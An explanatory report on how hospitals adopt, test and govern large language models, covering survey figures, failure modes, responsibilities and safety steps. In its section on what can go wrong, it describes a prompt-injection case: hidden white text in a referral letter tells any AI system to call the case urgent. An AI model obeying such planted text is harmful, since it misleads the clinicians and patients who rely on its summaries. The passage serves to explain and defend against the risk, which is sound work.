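# How healthcare organisations test and safeguard large language models

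## What are hospitals using large language models for, and what can go wrong?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to a prompt, which is the question, instruction or document a user gives it. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next word in a passage. To answer a prompt, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Investigating expectations and needs regarding the use of large language models*, a study of Bavarian university clinics, attributes the models' wide range of abilities to this next-word prediction. The models' best-known fault is that they can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, because nothing in this method checks the sentence against a patient's record.

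Hospitals had long used predictive AI, such as software that scores a patient's risk of sepsis, before they adopted large language models. They can check a risk score against what later happens to the patient. A note written by a language model is harder to check, because many different notes could be acceptable and one wrong word could matter a great deal.

### The main uses

The most common use is the ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's roll-out, describes how it works. With consent, the tool records the conversation, and an LLM turns the recording into a formatted draft in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's software for patient records. The clinician then reviews, edits and signs the note. Scribes appeal because they save time,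 though the savings look modest so far. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites a study of 1,800 clinicians at five academic medical centres in which scribe users saved about 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of patient care.

LLMs also draft replies to the messages patients send through online portals. Garewal cites an analysis in which these messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. Other tools condense a long record into a discharge summary or a handover for the next nursing shift. For billing, an LLM can suggest codes from the chart or draft a prior authorisation, which is a request for an insurer's approval before treatment.

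Clinicians also put questions to general-purpose models. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot of ChatGPT Enterprise at the Mayo Clinic. At the start, 11 of 20 respondents mentioned using it for clinical reasoning. By the end, 5 of 17 did, and documentation and summarising had become the most common use. Several said that for higher-stakes questions they still preferred tools that link to evidence. The samples were small, and because the surveys were anonymous, the change could reflect either new habits or different respondents.

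Patient-facing chatbots differ from all of these uses because their answers usually reach the patient without a clinician reading them first.

### How widely hospitals use them

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of 2,174 US hospitals surveyed between April and September 2024 used a large language model integrated with their electronic health record system. Another 24.7% planned to within a year. The remaining 43.7% planned to later, had no plans or did not know.

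The same three researchers repeated the exercise with the 2025 survey in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). They report that 77% of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI, which produces new text or images. They describe this as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 77% includes tools that run outside the EHR, which the earlier figure left out. The comparable figure is 61%, which is still close to double the 2024 rate and slightly above the 56% expected from hospitals' own plans.

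The 2025 survey also broke adoption down by use, which the 2024 analysis could not do:

| Use of generative AI | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ambient documentation of consultations | 73% |
| Suggesting billing codes from the chart | 45% |
| Drafting patient-portal messages | 42% |
| Writing discharge summaries for patients | 34% |
| Summarising the chart for nursing handover | 33% |
| Patient-facing chatbot | 32% |
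| Drafting prior authorisations | 30% |
| Summarising the chart when a patient changes care setting | 26% |

The table counts a hospital as a user whether one clinic or every ward has the tool, so it shows how many hospitals have a tool, not how much they use it. It has no row for clinical question answering. The closest item, clinical decision support, was at 54%, but that figure covers older predictive software as well as LLMs.

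Evidence from Epic, the largest US supplier of EHRs, supports the high figure for scribes. In *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, Yang and Graetz (2026) used Epic's customer information instead of a survey and found that 62.6% of hospitals on Epic belonged to a health system that had installed an ambient scribe, or was installing one, by June 2025. They counted only the 12 products listed in Epic's marketplace.

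Which hospitals adopted LLMs first matters for safety. In 2024, 48.8% of hospitals using Epic's electronic health record (EHR) system used an integrated LLM, compared with 15.6% of those using Oracle's. Everson and colleagues also examined whether hospitals tested their predictive AI for accuracy, tested it for bias, and monitored it after launch. Among hospitals that used an LLM or planned to within a year, those doing all three for most of their models were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be current users than those doing only one. Hospitals doing none were also less likely to be current users, so less evaluation did not consistently go with more LLM use. Everson and colleagues suggest that the EHR supplier and the money to buy tools may drive adoption more than the ability to evaluate them locally. The gap between Epic and Oracle customers fits this explanation, but a one-off survey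 cannot prove it.

Figures from outside the US are patchier. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14% of 1,003 UK general practitioners (GPs) surveyed in August 2025 used an ambient scribe. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of 598 GPs were using one and another 23% had done so in the past. Growth in use may explain some of the difference, but so may the choice of respondents, since Blease and colleagues describe theirs as a convenience sample. In the European Union, 63% of member states use chatbots to support patient engagement, according to a World Health Organization finding cited in UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*. That figure counts countries, so it gives little idea of how many hospitals use them.

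In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the public announcements of China's top 100 hospitals for uses of DeepSeek, a Chinese open-source LLM. By late June 2025 they had found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals, the earliest from 10 February that year. The most common purpose was helping to form a diagnosis (60% of deployments), ahead of clinical documentation (50%). These are the purposes hospitals announced, and doctors may use the systems less, or differently.

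Published research does not match this pattern of use very well. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies and found only four on administrative uses, although nearly half of US hospitals now use AI to suggest billing codes. Only nine of the 78 examined a model used in real clinical care.

### What can go wrong

A hallucination is content in the output that the source record or the facts do not support. For example, a scribe's note might record that the patient's lungs were clear when the doctor never listened to them. An omission is important information missing from the output, such as a patient's parting remark that she has stopped taking her blood thinner. Omissions are arguably harder to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong and the reader has to remember what is missing. One GP in the survey by Blease and colleagues complained that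 scribes "miss important bits".

In that survey, 32% of the 141 GPs who used a scribe saw errors often or always. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor, while 14% rated them significant to critical. These figures are doctors' impressions, and nobody checked the notes independently. The respondents were also early adopters, 86% of whom used the same product, Heidi Health.

Bias here means that a tool works systematically worse for some groups of patients. A scribe might record "fifteen units" of insulin as "fifty" more often when the speaker has a strong regional accent. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns of uneven performance with accents, dialects, speech disorders and people who speak English as a second language. Among the GPs who used scribes, 31% said errors were more frequent with patients whose first language was not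 English, and 21% said so of patients with speech impairments. The largest share, 38%, said errors were more frequent in consultations with several people in the room.

A privacy leak occurs when patient information reaches someone who has no right to it. For example, a doctor in a hurry might paste a named patient's discharge letter into a personal chatbot account that the hospital has not approved. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* therefore tells staff to check that their organisation has approved a product before they use it. Users can still have concerns after approval. At the end of the Mayo Clinic pilot, 7 of 17 respondents raised concerns about privacy or data security, although the hospital had told them that the account complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

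Prompt injection is text in a document or message that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a referral letter might contain an instruction, in tiny white type, for any AI system to describe the case as urgent. A clinician would not see this line, but the model would process it with the rest of the letter and might mark the case as urgent in its summary. The risk is greater for tools that take in text from outside the hospital, such as those that draft messages or summarise records.

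Unsafe advice is a recommendation that could harm a patient who followed it. A chatbot that tells someone with crushing chest pain to rest and book an appointment next week has given unsafe advice, even if every general statement in its answer is true. Jiang and colleagues found that 13 of 27 published studies of DeepSeek mentioned inappropriate recommendations as a risk, but only 1 of the 58 hospital disclosures did. Hospital announcements are partly publicity, and none of the studies tested the hospitals' own versions, so the difference shows more about what hospitals choose to disclose than about how safe their systems are.

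The harm these failures cause depends heavily on who sees the output first. A clinician has a chance to correct an AI scribe's draft, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking, makes them more likely to miss errors. A patient reading a chatbot's answer at home may have no way to tell that it is wrong.

### Who controls what

The developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, trains the model. A vendor builds and sells a healthcare product based on the model, and writes the product's standing instructions and its connections to other software. The deployer, such as a hospital, puts the product into use and chooses the settings, users and workflow. One company can have more than one role. For example, an EHR supplier that adds LLM features to its own software is also a vendor.

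A hospital that uses an ambient scribe can control what happens around the LLM, but not the model itself. When a doctor starts a recording, the vendor's software transcribes the speech and sends the transcript to an LLM with instructions and a note template. The draft note then appears in the EHR. The hospital can require human review, in which a person checks the model's output, by keeping every draft out of the final record until a clinician signs it. It can also limit the scribe to certain clinics, change the note template, or tell staff to switch the tool off when an interpreter is present.

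Retraining a model means changing its weights, which the hospital usually does not have. The developer or vendor normally holds them and often uses them to serve many other customers. When a doctor corrects "left knee" to "right knee" in a note, the model does not change unless the vendor collects such corrections and trains on them. The vendor may also update the model and change the tool's behaviour without the hospital altering anything.

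Among US hospitals with generative AI, 29% reported using self-developed tools, 85% used tools from a third party, and 61% used tools from their EHR supplier. Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" mostly means adapting commercial models, for instance by rewriting the prompts.

The Chinese deployments are more of an exception. DeepSeek's developer publishes the model's weights, and at least 37 of the 58 deployments ran on private systems. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* lists Peking Union Medical College Hospital and the PLA General Hospital, where data must stay within the hospital, among those running the model locally. Such a hospital can in principle retrain the model, but it also takes on testing and maintenance that a vendor would otherwise share.

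Having less control over an AI system does not reduce a hospital's legal responsibility for it. NHS England warns that health service organisations may still be liable for claims arising from AI products, particularly where the practitioner's duty of care to the patient cannot be delegated. It advises them to set out the supplier's responsibilities and liability in the contract. For most hospitals, the contract is the main way to influence the parts of the system they cannot change themselves.

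### Safety steps from purchase to daily use

The steps below are in roughly the order a hospital takes them, though several continue for as long as the tool is in use.

| Stage | Step | What it means | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Supervised fine-tuning | Further training of a model on examples of good answers | Developer or vendor |
| Before sale | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Training a model to produce answers that people rate more highly | Developer |
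| Purchase | Risk assessment | Listing how the tool could harm patients or expose their data, and how to prevent it | Hospital, with the vendor's evidence |
| Before launch | Local validation | Testing the tool on the hospital's own patients, records and workflows | Hospital |
| Before launch, and after big changes | Red teaming | Deliberately trying to make the system fail, to find its weaknesses | Developer, vendor or hospital |
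| Launch | Pilot | Letting a limited group use the tool for a limited time | Hospital |
| Daily use | Guardrail | A control that blocks, changes or redirects inputs or outputs while the model runs | Mostly the vendor |
| Daily use | Human review | A person's check of the output before or after its use | Hospital staff |
| Daily use | Monitoring | Tracking errors and usage to catch drift, a change in the tool's performance over time | Hospital and vendor |
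| When someone needs an explanation | Interpretability tool | A method for finding out why a model gave an output, or what happens inside it | Mostly developers and researchers |

NHS England's guidance requires hospitals that use AI scribes to carry out much of this sequence. The hospital must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, complete a data protection assessment and confirm that the supplier has done its own safety paperwork. A pilot may last up to four months, and the supplier must still follow all the rules during it. Once the scribe is running, users must review and approve each output before anyone acts on it. The hospital must also collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

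## Which safety steps do healthcare organisations report, and which are rare?

NHS England's guidance sets out what a hospital should do before and after it starts using an ambient scribe, but evidence of what organisations actually do comes mostly from surveys. In these, most organisations report some form of human involvement and a committee that oversees AI. Far fewer report red teaming, guardrails or tests for particular failures such as hallucination. This rough order is consistent across surveys, but the exact percentages are much less reliable, because only one survey of healthcare organisations seems to have named these steps in its questions, and it dates from early 2024.

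### The survey that named the steps

The research firm Gradient Flow ran the survey online from 12 February to 15 March 2024. John Snow Labs, which sells language models and related software to healthcare organisations, sponsored it. John Snow Labs' *Generative AI in Healthcare* reports 304 responses, but its safety results cover only the 196 people whose organisations were evaluating, using or deploying generative AI. They reported which steps their organisation took to test and improve its models.

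| Step | All respondents | By role or company size |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | 55% | 58% of technical leaders |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 39% small, 25% medium, 26% large |
| Interpretability tools | 25% | 22% of technical leaders |
| Adversarial testing | 23% | 29% of technical leaders |
| Red teaming | 18% to 25% | 25% of technical leaders, 18% of others |
| Tools to reduce bias | 18% to 25% | 31% of technical leaders, 18% of others |
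| Guardrails | 15% to 25% | 23% small, 30% medium, 15% large |

"Technical leaders" are the respondents in leadership positions. Small companies have up to 500 employees and large ones more than 5,000.

The ranges in the last three rows are estimates. Each overall figure should lie between those of its lowest and highest subgroups, and it cannot exceed 25%, because John Snow Labs ranks interpretability tools third at that level. If the 196 respondents were split by company size as the full sample was, about 21% used guardrails.

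The 55% figure for human in the loop may include organisations where no clinician checks what the model writes. The press release from the survey's sponsor, John Snow Labs, *Generative AI Practitioners in Healthcare Prioritize Industry-Specific and Task-Specific Models*, describes the approach as data scientists and domain experts working together on training, testing and fine-tuning. That description covers a nurse who labels sample summaries while a company builds its product. It would probably also cover a doctor who reads every draft note before signing it, but the survey does not distinguish between the two.

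Gradient Flow also asked what organisations tested their models for:

| Requirement | Share testing for it |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 32% |
| Explainability (whether people can understand why the model gave an answer) | 27% |
| Leakage of private data | 27% |
| Bias | 26% |
| Hallucinations and disinformation | 26% |
| Freshness (whether the model's information is up to date) | 24% |
| Prompt injection | 11% |
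| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 8% |

Only about a quarter tested for hallucinations, although respondents rated accuracy as the most important criterion for evaluating a model. The order was different among technical leaders, of whom 35% tested for data leakage, 33% for hallucinations and 22% for fairness. Among people in other roles, 35% tested for fairness. John Snow Labs suggests that technical leaders understand the technical risks better. They may also know which tests their teams ran, while colleagues elsewhere assume that someone checked for fairness.

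According to the press release, most projects had not been tested for any of the listed requirements. The percentages in the table add up to 181%, so respondents reported at least 1.8 requirements on average. If more than half reported none, the others must have averaged more than 3.6 each. The release may only mean that each requirement was reported by fewer than half of the respondents, which is a much weaker claim.

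These results describe an early stage in healthcare's use of LLMs. In early 2024, the most common uses in the survey were answering patients' questions (21%) and medical chatbots (20%), and 36% of respondents used small models built for specific healthcare tasks. By 2025, ambient scribes were the most common use in US hospitals. Only 25% of the full 2024 sample had a generative AI tool in production, equivalent to roughly 39% of the 196 respondents who answered about safety. An organisation that is still comparing products has little reason to build guardrails, so low figures from these respondents do not mean that hospitals with live tools were neglecting them.

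### How reliable the 2024 percentages are

Even if the 196 respondents had been a random sample, chance alone would leave a wide range for the true figures: about 17% to 29% for adversarial testing and about 48% to 62% for human in the loop. Human in the loop is clearly ahead of every other step, but the order of interpretability tools, adversarial testing, red teaming and guardrails could easily change in another sample.

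The evidence for differences between groups is weaker still. On the same assumption about company sizes, the guardrail figures of 15%, 30% and 23% are each based on about 14 people's answers. Medium-sized companies may really use guardrails twice as often as large ones, but a few different answers would remove the gap. The difference in red teaming between technical leaders and everyone else could easily be due to chance.

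Gradient Flow recruited respondents through online advertising, social media, its own newsletter and industry partners, so they were not a random sample. People who read a newsletter about AI probably work for organisations that are keener on AI than most, and perhaps better at testing it. This would raise the figures, while the many organisations without a live tool would lower them. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

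Only 46% of the full sample worked for healthcare providers. If the share was similar among the 196, about 90 of them did. The rest seem to have included drug developers and technology companies, and some answers make little sense for a typical hospital. For example, 36% of medium-sized companies reported quantisation or pruning, which shrink a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A hospital that buys its scribe from a vendor usually has no model to shrink or fine-tune, so the 32% for supervised fine-tuning probably reflects companies that build or adapt models more than hospitals.

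The answer options also overlap. Adversarial testing and red teaming were separate choices, although many people use the terms for the same work. A team that tried to trick its chatbot into giving dangerous advice could have ticked either or both. The share doing at least one could be anywhere from about 23% to 48%, depending on how many ticked both. Fairness and bias overlap as well, and an expert who writes example answers for fine-tuning is arguably also a human in the loop.

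Some of the published figures are inconsistent. John Snow Labs reports that 36% of all respondents used small healthcare-specific models, but puts the share at 54% in large companies, 57% in medium-sized ones and 34% in small ones. The overall figure could be 36% only if about nine in ten respondents worked for small companies, but 30% of the sample did. Perhaps some people did not state their employer's size, so the totals and the breakdowns describe different groups. The ranges for red teaming, guardrails and bias tools in the first table could be inaccurate for the same reason.

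The sponsor, John Snow Labs, also had an interest in the results. In its press release, the company gives most prominence to the preference for healthcare-specific models and the popularity of human-in-the-loop workflows, and it recommends using both. A sponsor can shape a survey through the questions it pays for and the results it publicises, though Gradient Flow has a statement of editorial independence and nothing suggests that anyone altered the answers.

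### What newer surveys add

No second healthcare edition seems to have followed. Gradient Flow ran a survey on AI governance between February and May 2025, but only 14% of its 351 respondents, about 49 people, worked in healthcare. Excluding organisations with no interest in generative AI, 48% monitored their AI systems in production and 54% had a written plan for AI incidents. Gradient Flow warns that its yes/no question could not measure how thorough those plans were. Its figure for monitoring at small companies is unclear because the write-up gives both 9% and 29%.

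The newer surveys of healthcare organisations mostly cover governance, including who approves AI tools, who keeps a list of them and who is responsible when something goes wrong. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) presents a survey by the Pittsburgh health system and KLAS Research, which rates healthcare software. *AI Adoption Survey Reveals Healthcare's Governance Gap And Drive Toward Agentic Usage* (2025), from the risk-management software company Censinet, presents a survey by the CHIME Foundation, an affiliate of a professional association for hospital technology executives. Censinet (2026) also announced results from a yearly benchmarking study that it runs with the American Hospital Association and other partners. In November and December 2024, HIMSS (2025), a membership organisation for health technology, surveyed people responsible for cybersecurity.

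| Survey | Respondents | Practice | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPMC and KLAS, 2026 | 25 health system executives | Evaluates outside AI tools before deployment | 92% |
| UPMC and KLAS, 2026 | 25 health system executives | Has a data platform or environment for testing AI | 44% |
| CHIME Foundation, 2025 | 51 healthcare organisations | Has an AI governance committee | 84% |
| CHIME Foundation, 2025 | 51 healthcare organisations | Requires documented approval before launch | 59% |
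| CHIME Foundation, 2025 | 51 healthcare organisations | Detects AI in its products automatically | 10% |
| Censinet benchmarking, 2026 | Number not given in the announcement | Has an AI governance committee | 70% |
| Censinet benchmarking, 2026 | Number not given in the announcement | Keeps an organisation-wide list of its AI | 30% |
| HIMSS, 2024 | 273 cybersecurity professionals | Has an approval process for AI | 47% |
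| HIMSS, 2024 | 273 cybersecurity professionals | Has a written policy on acceptable use of AI | 42% |
| HIMSS, 2024 | 273 cybersecurity professionals | Actively monitors the use of AI | 31% |

Committees are common in these surveys, but practical controls are less common. A committee costs less to set up than a test environment, which needs data, software and staff. In the CHIME Foundation survey, 84% of organisations had a committee but only 59% had a rule that tools need approval before launch, so at least a quarter of those with a committee may have lacked the rule. Ethics specialists sat on only 25% of committees, while chief information officers sat on 63%.

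The lack of an inventory matters because a hospital cannot test an AI feature it does not know about, such as a chatbot that a vendor adds to a scheduling system in a routine update. According to Censinet, 51% of the organisations found AI features that vendors had added to existing products through informal discovery, and 51% found them through vendors' release notes. The benchmarking study found that more than half had no documented way to detect them.

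HIMSS uses "guardrails" to mean policies and processes that manage the risks of AI, so its figures don't measure how many organisations run software that blocks a model's unsafe outputs. Its monitoring question is about the use of AI across an organisation's systems and devices. A hospital could answer yes because it watches for staff who paste records into unapproved chatbots, even if it never checks whether its AI scribe's notes are accurate.

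The samples are also small. With 25 executives, the 44% who had somewhere to test AI could represent about 27% to 63% of similar organisations, and the 92% who evaluate tools could represent about 75% to 98%. With 51 organisations, the 59% with an approval process could represent roughly 45% to 71%. Half of HIMSS's respondents worked for healthcare providers, and the rest came from vendors, consultancies, government and elsewhere. As in 2024, the organisations publicising the results have products to promote. UPMC promotes Ahavi, its own platform for testing AI, in its announcement, and Censinet announced new products for keeping AI inventories alongside its finding that few organisations have one. Both organisations' products address the gaps they reported, though those gaps may be real.

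None of these surveys included a question about how often clinicians review a model's output. The nearest recent evidence is a November 2025 survey of opinions, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (2025). Healthcare leaders preferred AI with human oversight and considered unsupervised AI risky in high-stakes settings. Their opinions don't show whether clinicians check the output, since busy doctors may sign notes without reading them even where leaders favour oversight.

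The most recent figures on red teaming and output filters come from outside healthcare. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) surveyed 113 chief information security officers across industries. Of these, 16% reported red teaming and adversarial testing designed for AI, 15% reported output filtering or guardrails on responses, 19% reported defences against prompt injection, and 31% reported logging and monitoring prompts. A larger share, 66%, had a separate AI policy.

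The 2024 healthcare figures for adversarial testing and red teaming look similar to or slightly higher than those from IANS, so there is no sign that healthcare was unusually far behind. The comparison is loose because the surveys are two years apart and asked different kinds of people. The IANS figures also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In that survey, 16% of organisations listed adversarial testing among the controls they use. About 71% had not yet carried it out on their AI systems, which implies that up to 29% had. Some may have tested once and never made it a routine.

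### What US hospitals report about local evaluation

The best survey data on testing come from the American Hospital Association, which sends a technology questionnaire to the chief executive of every US hospital. Unlike the surveys above, it starts from a complete list of hospitals, and researchers can adjust the results for the types of hospital that tend not to reply. But the published results on testing cover predictive AI, such as sepsis risk scores, not LLMs.

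Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the answers for the US government. They looked at whether hospitals had evaluated their predictive models on data from their own hospital or health system, a form of local validation. These were the answers from hospitals with predictive AI in 2024:

| Type of evaluation | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
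|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The first two columns add up, within rounding, to the headline figures: 82% of hospitals evaluated at least some models for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% after launch. Only about 3% to 5% reported no evaluation at all, and far more did not know. One hospital in five answered "don't know" on bias. Because the questionnaire goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's technology, this suggests that many hospitals either did not evaluate models for bias or did so where the technology staff could not see it.

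Between the two years, the share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The share that evaluated at least one model barely changed, so the increase came mainly from hospitals that already tested some models and began testing more.

Applying these figures to LLMs would be a mistake because LLM output is harder to check than a risk score. A hospital with a good routine for testing a readmission score may have none for testing discharge summaries written by an LLM.

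The American Hospital Association has also started asking hospitals what share of their generative AI tools, including LLMs, they have evaluated on local data for accuracy, for bias and after launch. The question appeared in its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) and again in its next questionnaire (American Hospital Association, 2026). Richwine and colleagues used the 2025 survey but did not report the answers to this question.

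Those answers would fill the largest gap in the evidence, but they would need careful reading. For predictive models, the questionnaire's examples of accuracy are sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy). For generative AI, the example is the "usefulness of generated text", so a hospital could ask ten doctors whether they liked the scribe's notes and report that it had evaluated accuracy, without counting hallucinations or omissions. Neither questionnaire includes questions about red teaming, guardrails that run alongside the model, or human review.

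### Why 92% can report testing when few report any one method

Nearly every organisation in the UPMC survey reports testing its AI tools, but in the 2024 survey no specific form of testing was reported by as many as a third of respondents. Organisations probably made some real progress between 2024 and 2026, but differences in the questions could explain most of the gap.

Organisations differ mainly in what they count as testing. In Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, the executives described a wide range of methods. Some organisations ran formal test cases with the vendor and required managers to sign off the results. Others ran a limited pilot or a proof of concept, tried the tool in a sandbox (a copy of the system cut off from real patients), or compared its output with human work. In dual coding, for example, a person and the tool assign billing codes to the same charts, and staff review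 the disagreements. An organisation that gave a scribe to five volunteers for a month could truthfully answer that it had evaluated the tool. But if nobody compared the notes with recordings of the consultations, the organisation would have learned whether the doctors liked the scribe but not how often it left out a drug allergy.

Each testing method also looks rare when organisations are split among several. Suppose 23 of 25 organisations test their tools, each using just one of five methods, with roughly equal numbers using each. Then 92% of organisations would test their tools, but only about 18% would use any given method.

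Reported rates also depend on how many of its tools an organisation has to test to be counted. An organisation with 20 AI tools may test two of them carefully and still say that it evaluates its tools before deployment. Chang and colleagues report that 73% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated at least a few of their models for bias in 2023, but only 44% did so for most or all of them. Healthcare Dive, summarising a *Health Affairs* study that used the same year's survey, reported that fewer than half of hospitals evaluated their tools for bias. Both the 73% figure and Healthcare Dive's are correct, but they give very different impressions of how common bias testing is.

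Finally, the two surveys had different respondents. UPMC and KLAS spoke to executives at health systems, more than 90% of which had already deployed AI from outside suppliers. Most of the organisations in the 2024 survey had no generative AI in production. The UPMC question also covered AI of every kind, so executives could have been thinking of an image-reading tool or a sepsis score.

The 44% of organisations with a test environment is probably a better guide to how many can test than the 92%. Even those organisations may not be able to use the environment for every tool. Some executives told UPMC and KLAS that they struggled to validate AI inside a vendor's platform, or could not easily run a product on their own data. Such problems are likely with an LLM feature built into the EHR.

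### Which organisations report doing more

US hospitals in multi-hospital systems are more likely than independent hospitals to evaluate their predictive models, and this gap is much wider than the one between large and small hospitals. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in a system evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. For bias, the figures were 62% and 31%. Among large hospitals, 74% evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 65% of small ones. A health system can have one team of analysts evaluate a model for all its hospitals, while an independent hospital has to find its own analysts.

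This also means that the hospital figures may overstate how much separate testing takes place, because each hospital counts separately even if one central team did the work for fifty of them. For-profit hospitals had the highest rates, at 83% for accuracy, 83% for bias and 81% after launch. These rates could be so similar because a few large chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals.

Accuracy testing also varied by EHR supplier. Among hospitals using Epic, 80% evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of those using other suppliers. Chang and colleagues did not adjust these comparisons for other differences between the hospitals. Epic's customers are often large systems with more money and staff, so the supplier may not be the reason for the gap.

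Organisations that build AI seem to test it more. The *Health Affairs* study found more local evaluation at hospitals that developed their own predictive models and at those with high operating margins. Censinet's benchmarking study found that organisations which develop, train or connect AI systems themselves covered more of the steps that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI framework sets out for identifying and measuring risk. Developers need to measure whether their tool works, and they have access to the parts they need to test. Most hospitals buy their LLM tools, so they have neither the same need to test nor the same access.

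In the benchmarking study, health systems with only rural sites matched others on basic cybersecurity but were twice as likely to have no AI governance at all. This is a particular concern for LLMs because small rural hospitals are no longer far behind in using them. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, a US category of small, remote hospitals, were less likely than others to use predictive AI after adjusting for other differences, but found no clear difference for generative AI. Testing at these hospitals was limited even for predictive models. In 2024, 47% evaluated most or all of them for bias, compared with 60% of other hospitals.

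The table below uses data from the survey by Everson and colleagues to compare hospitals' testing habits and LLM use more directly. It groups hospitals by how many of the three evaluation practices they applied to most or all of their predictive models in 2024, and shows how many in each group used an LLM inside their EHR.

| Practices applied to most predictive models | Share of hospitals with predictive AI | Already used an LLM | Planned to within a year |
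|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| One | 10% | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 11% | 55% | 21% |
| All three | 47% | 40% | 40% |

Hospitals with no regular testing were the least interested in LLMs. In each of the other groups, 76% to 80% used an LLM or planned to. Hospitals with all three practices differed from those other groups mainly in timing, with 40% already using an LLM and another 40% planning to within a year. Everson and colleagues suggest that these hospitals could have adopted LLMs sooner but wanted more evidence first.

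For-profit hospitals account for part of this pattern. They reported the most testing of predictive AI, but only 6.5% used an LLM in the EHR in 2024, and 51% planned to within a year. However, Everson and colleagues adjusted for ownership, EHR supplier and other characteristics when they found the 12-point gap in LLM use between hospitals with all three practices and those with one. That gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 20 points.

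The first hospitals to use LLMs seem to have been about average in how they checked their predictive AI. Among hospitals with predictive AI that already used an LLM, about 47% had all three practices in the table, the same share as among all hospitals with predictive AI. Those planning to start using an LLM within a year were more thorough, with about 64% having all three. The early users' record is still concerning, because about 23% of them applied none of the three practices to most of their predictive models.

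Adoption jumped by 2025, which shows that many of the hospitals that waited have since started using LLMs. If they applied their existing testing habits to LLMs, the typical hospital with an LLM may now be more careful than in 2024. But their methods for checking a sepsis score may equally have been of little use for checking a clinical note. The association's unpublished answers on generative AI could help show which happened.

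## How is a tool tested before release and monitored afterwards?

Hospitals test tools in very different ways, some much more thoroughly than others. A tool that summarises patients' records is a useful example of fuller testing, because reviewers can check each sentence of a summary against the record. The hospital first works out how the tool could cause harm. It then picks test cases, asks clinicians to score the summaries and tries the tool on a small scale. If it releases the tool, it keeps checking samples of the summaries and collecting reports of errors.

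### A hospital that built its own assistant

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built an LLM assistant into its Epic EHR and runs the model on its own server. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) describe the system in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*. A doctor types a question about a patient. The software adds the patient's basic data and up to 20 clinical documents to the prompt, and the model writes an answer with a list of its sources.

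Before the launch, the hospital completed a data protection assessment and notified the Belgian medicines regulator. A network of doctors from several specialties, known as "EHR champions", reviewed the assistant for an hour in a test environment. Then 28 senior physicians used it in their daily work for a month.

The physicians could rate 815 answers and rated 47 of them, 25 positively and 22 negatively. The most common reason they gave for a negative rating was omission, in six cases, and they cited hallucination in one. One physician noticed that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not to pathology. The cause was a fault in how the hospital's software indexed pathology results, which no public benchmark could have revealed. Another physician rated an answer positively but commented that the assistant had described an eye operation wrongly, so counting ratings alone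 would have missed the error.

The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used it in 14,910 conversations but rated fewer than 1% of its answers. Griot and colleagues set out to measure adoption rather than accuracy, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell how common errors are from so few ratings. They suggest checking random samples of conversations instead.

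### Working out what could go wrong

The risk of a summary depends on what its reader will do with it. A family doctor who has known a patient for ten years will probably spot a wrong diagnosis in it, but an on-call surgeon who has never met the patient may act on it.

Stanford Health Care in California has had rules since 2023 for sorting AI tools into risk tiers, assessing them before launch and monitoring them afterwards, according to *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026). Some tools also go through an ethics assessment, in which staff consider who benefits, who bears the risks and whether to tell patients. Under EU law, Saint-Luc's assistant corresponds to class IIa, the second-lowest of the four main risk classes for medical devices.

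In England, this reasoning goes into a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use. The hazard log that NHS England requires for ambient scribes provides much of the detail. For each hazard, staff record the possible cause, the harm it could do and the measures that reduce the risk.

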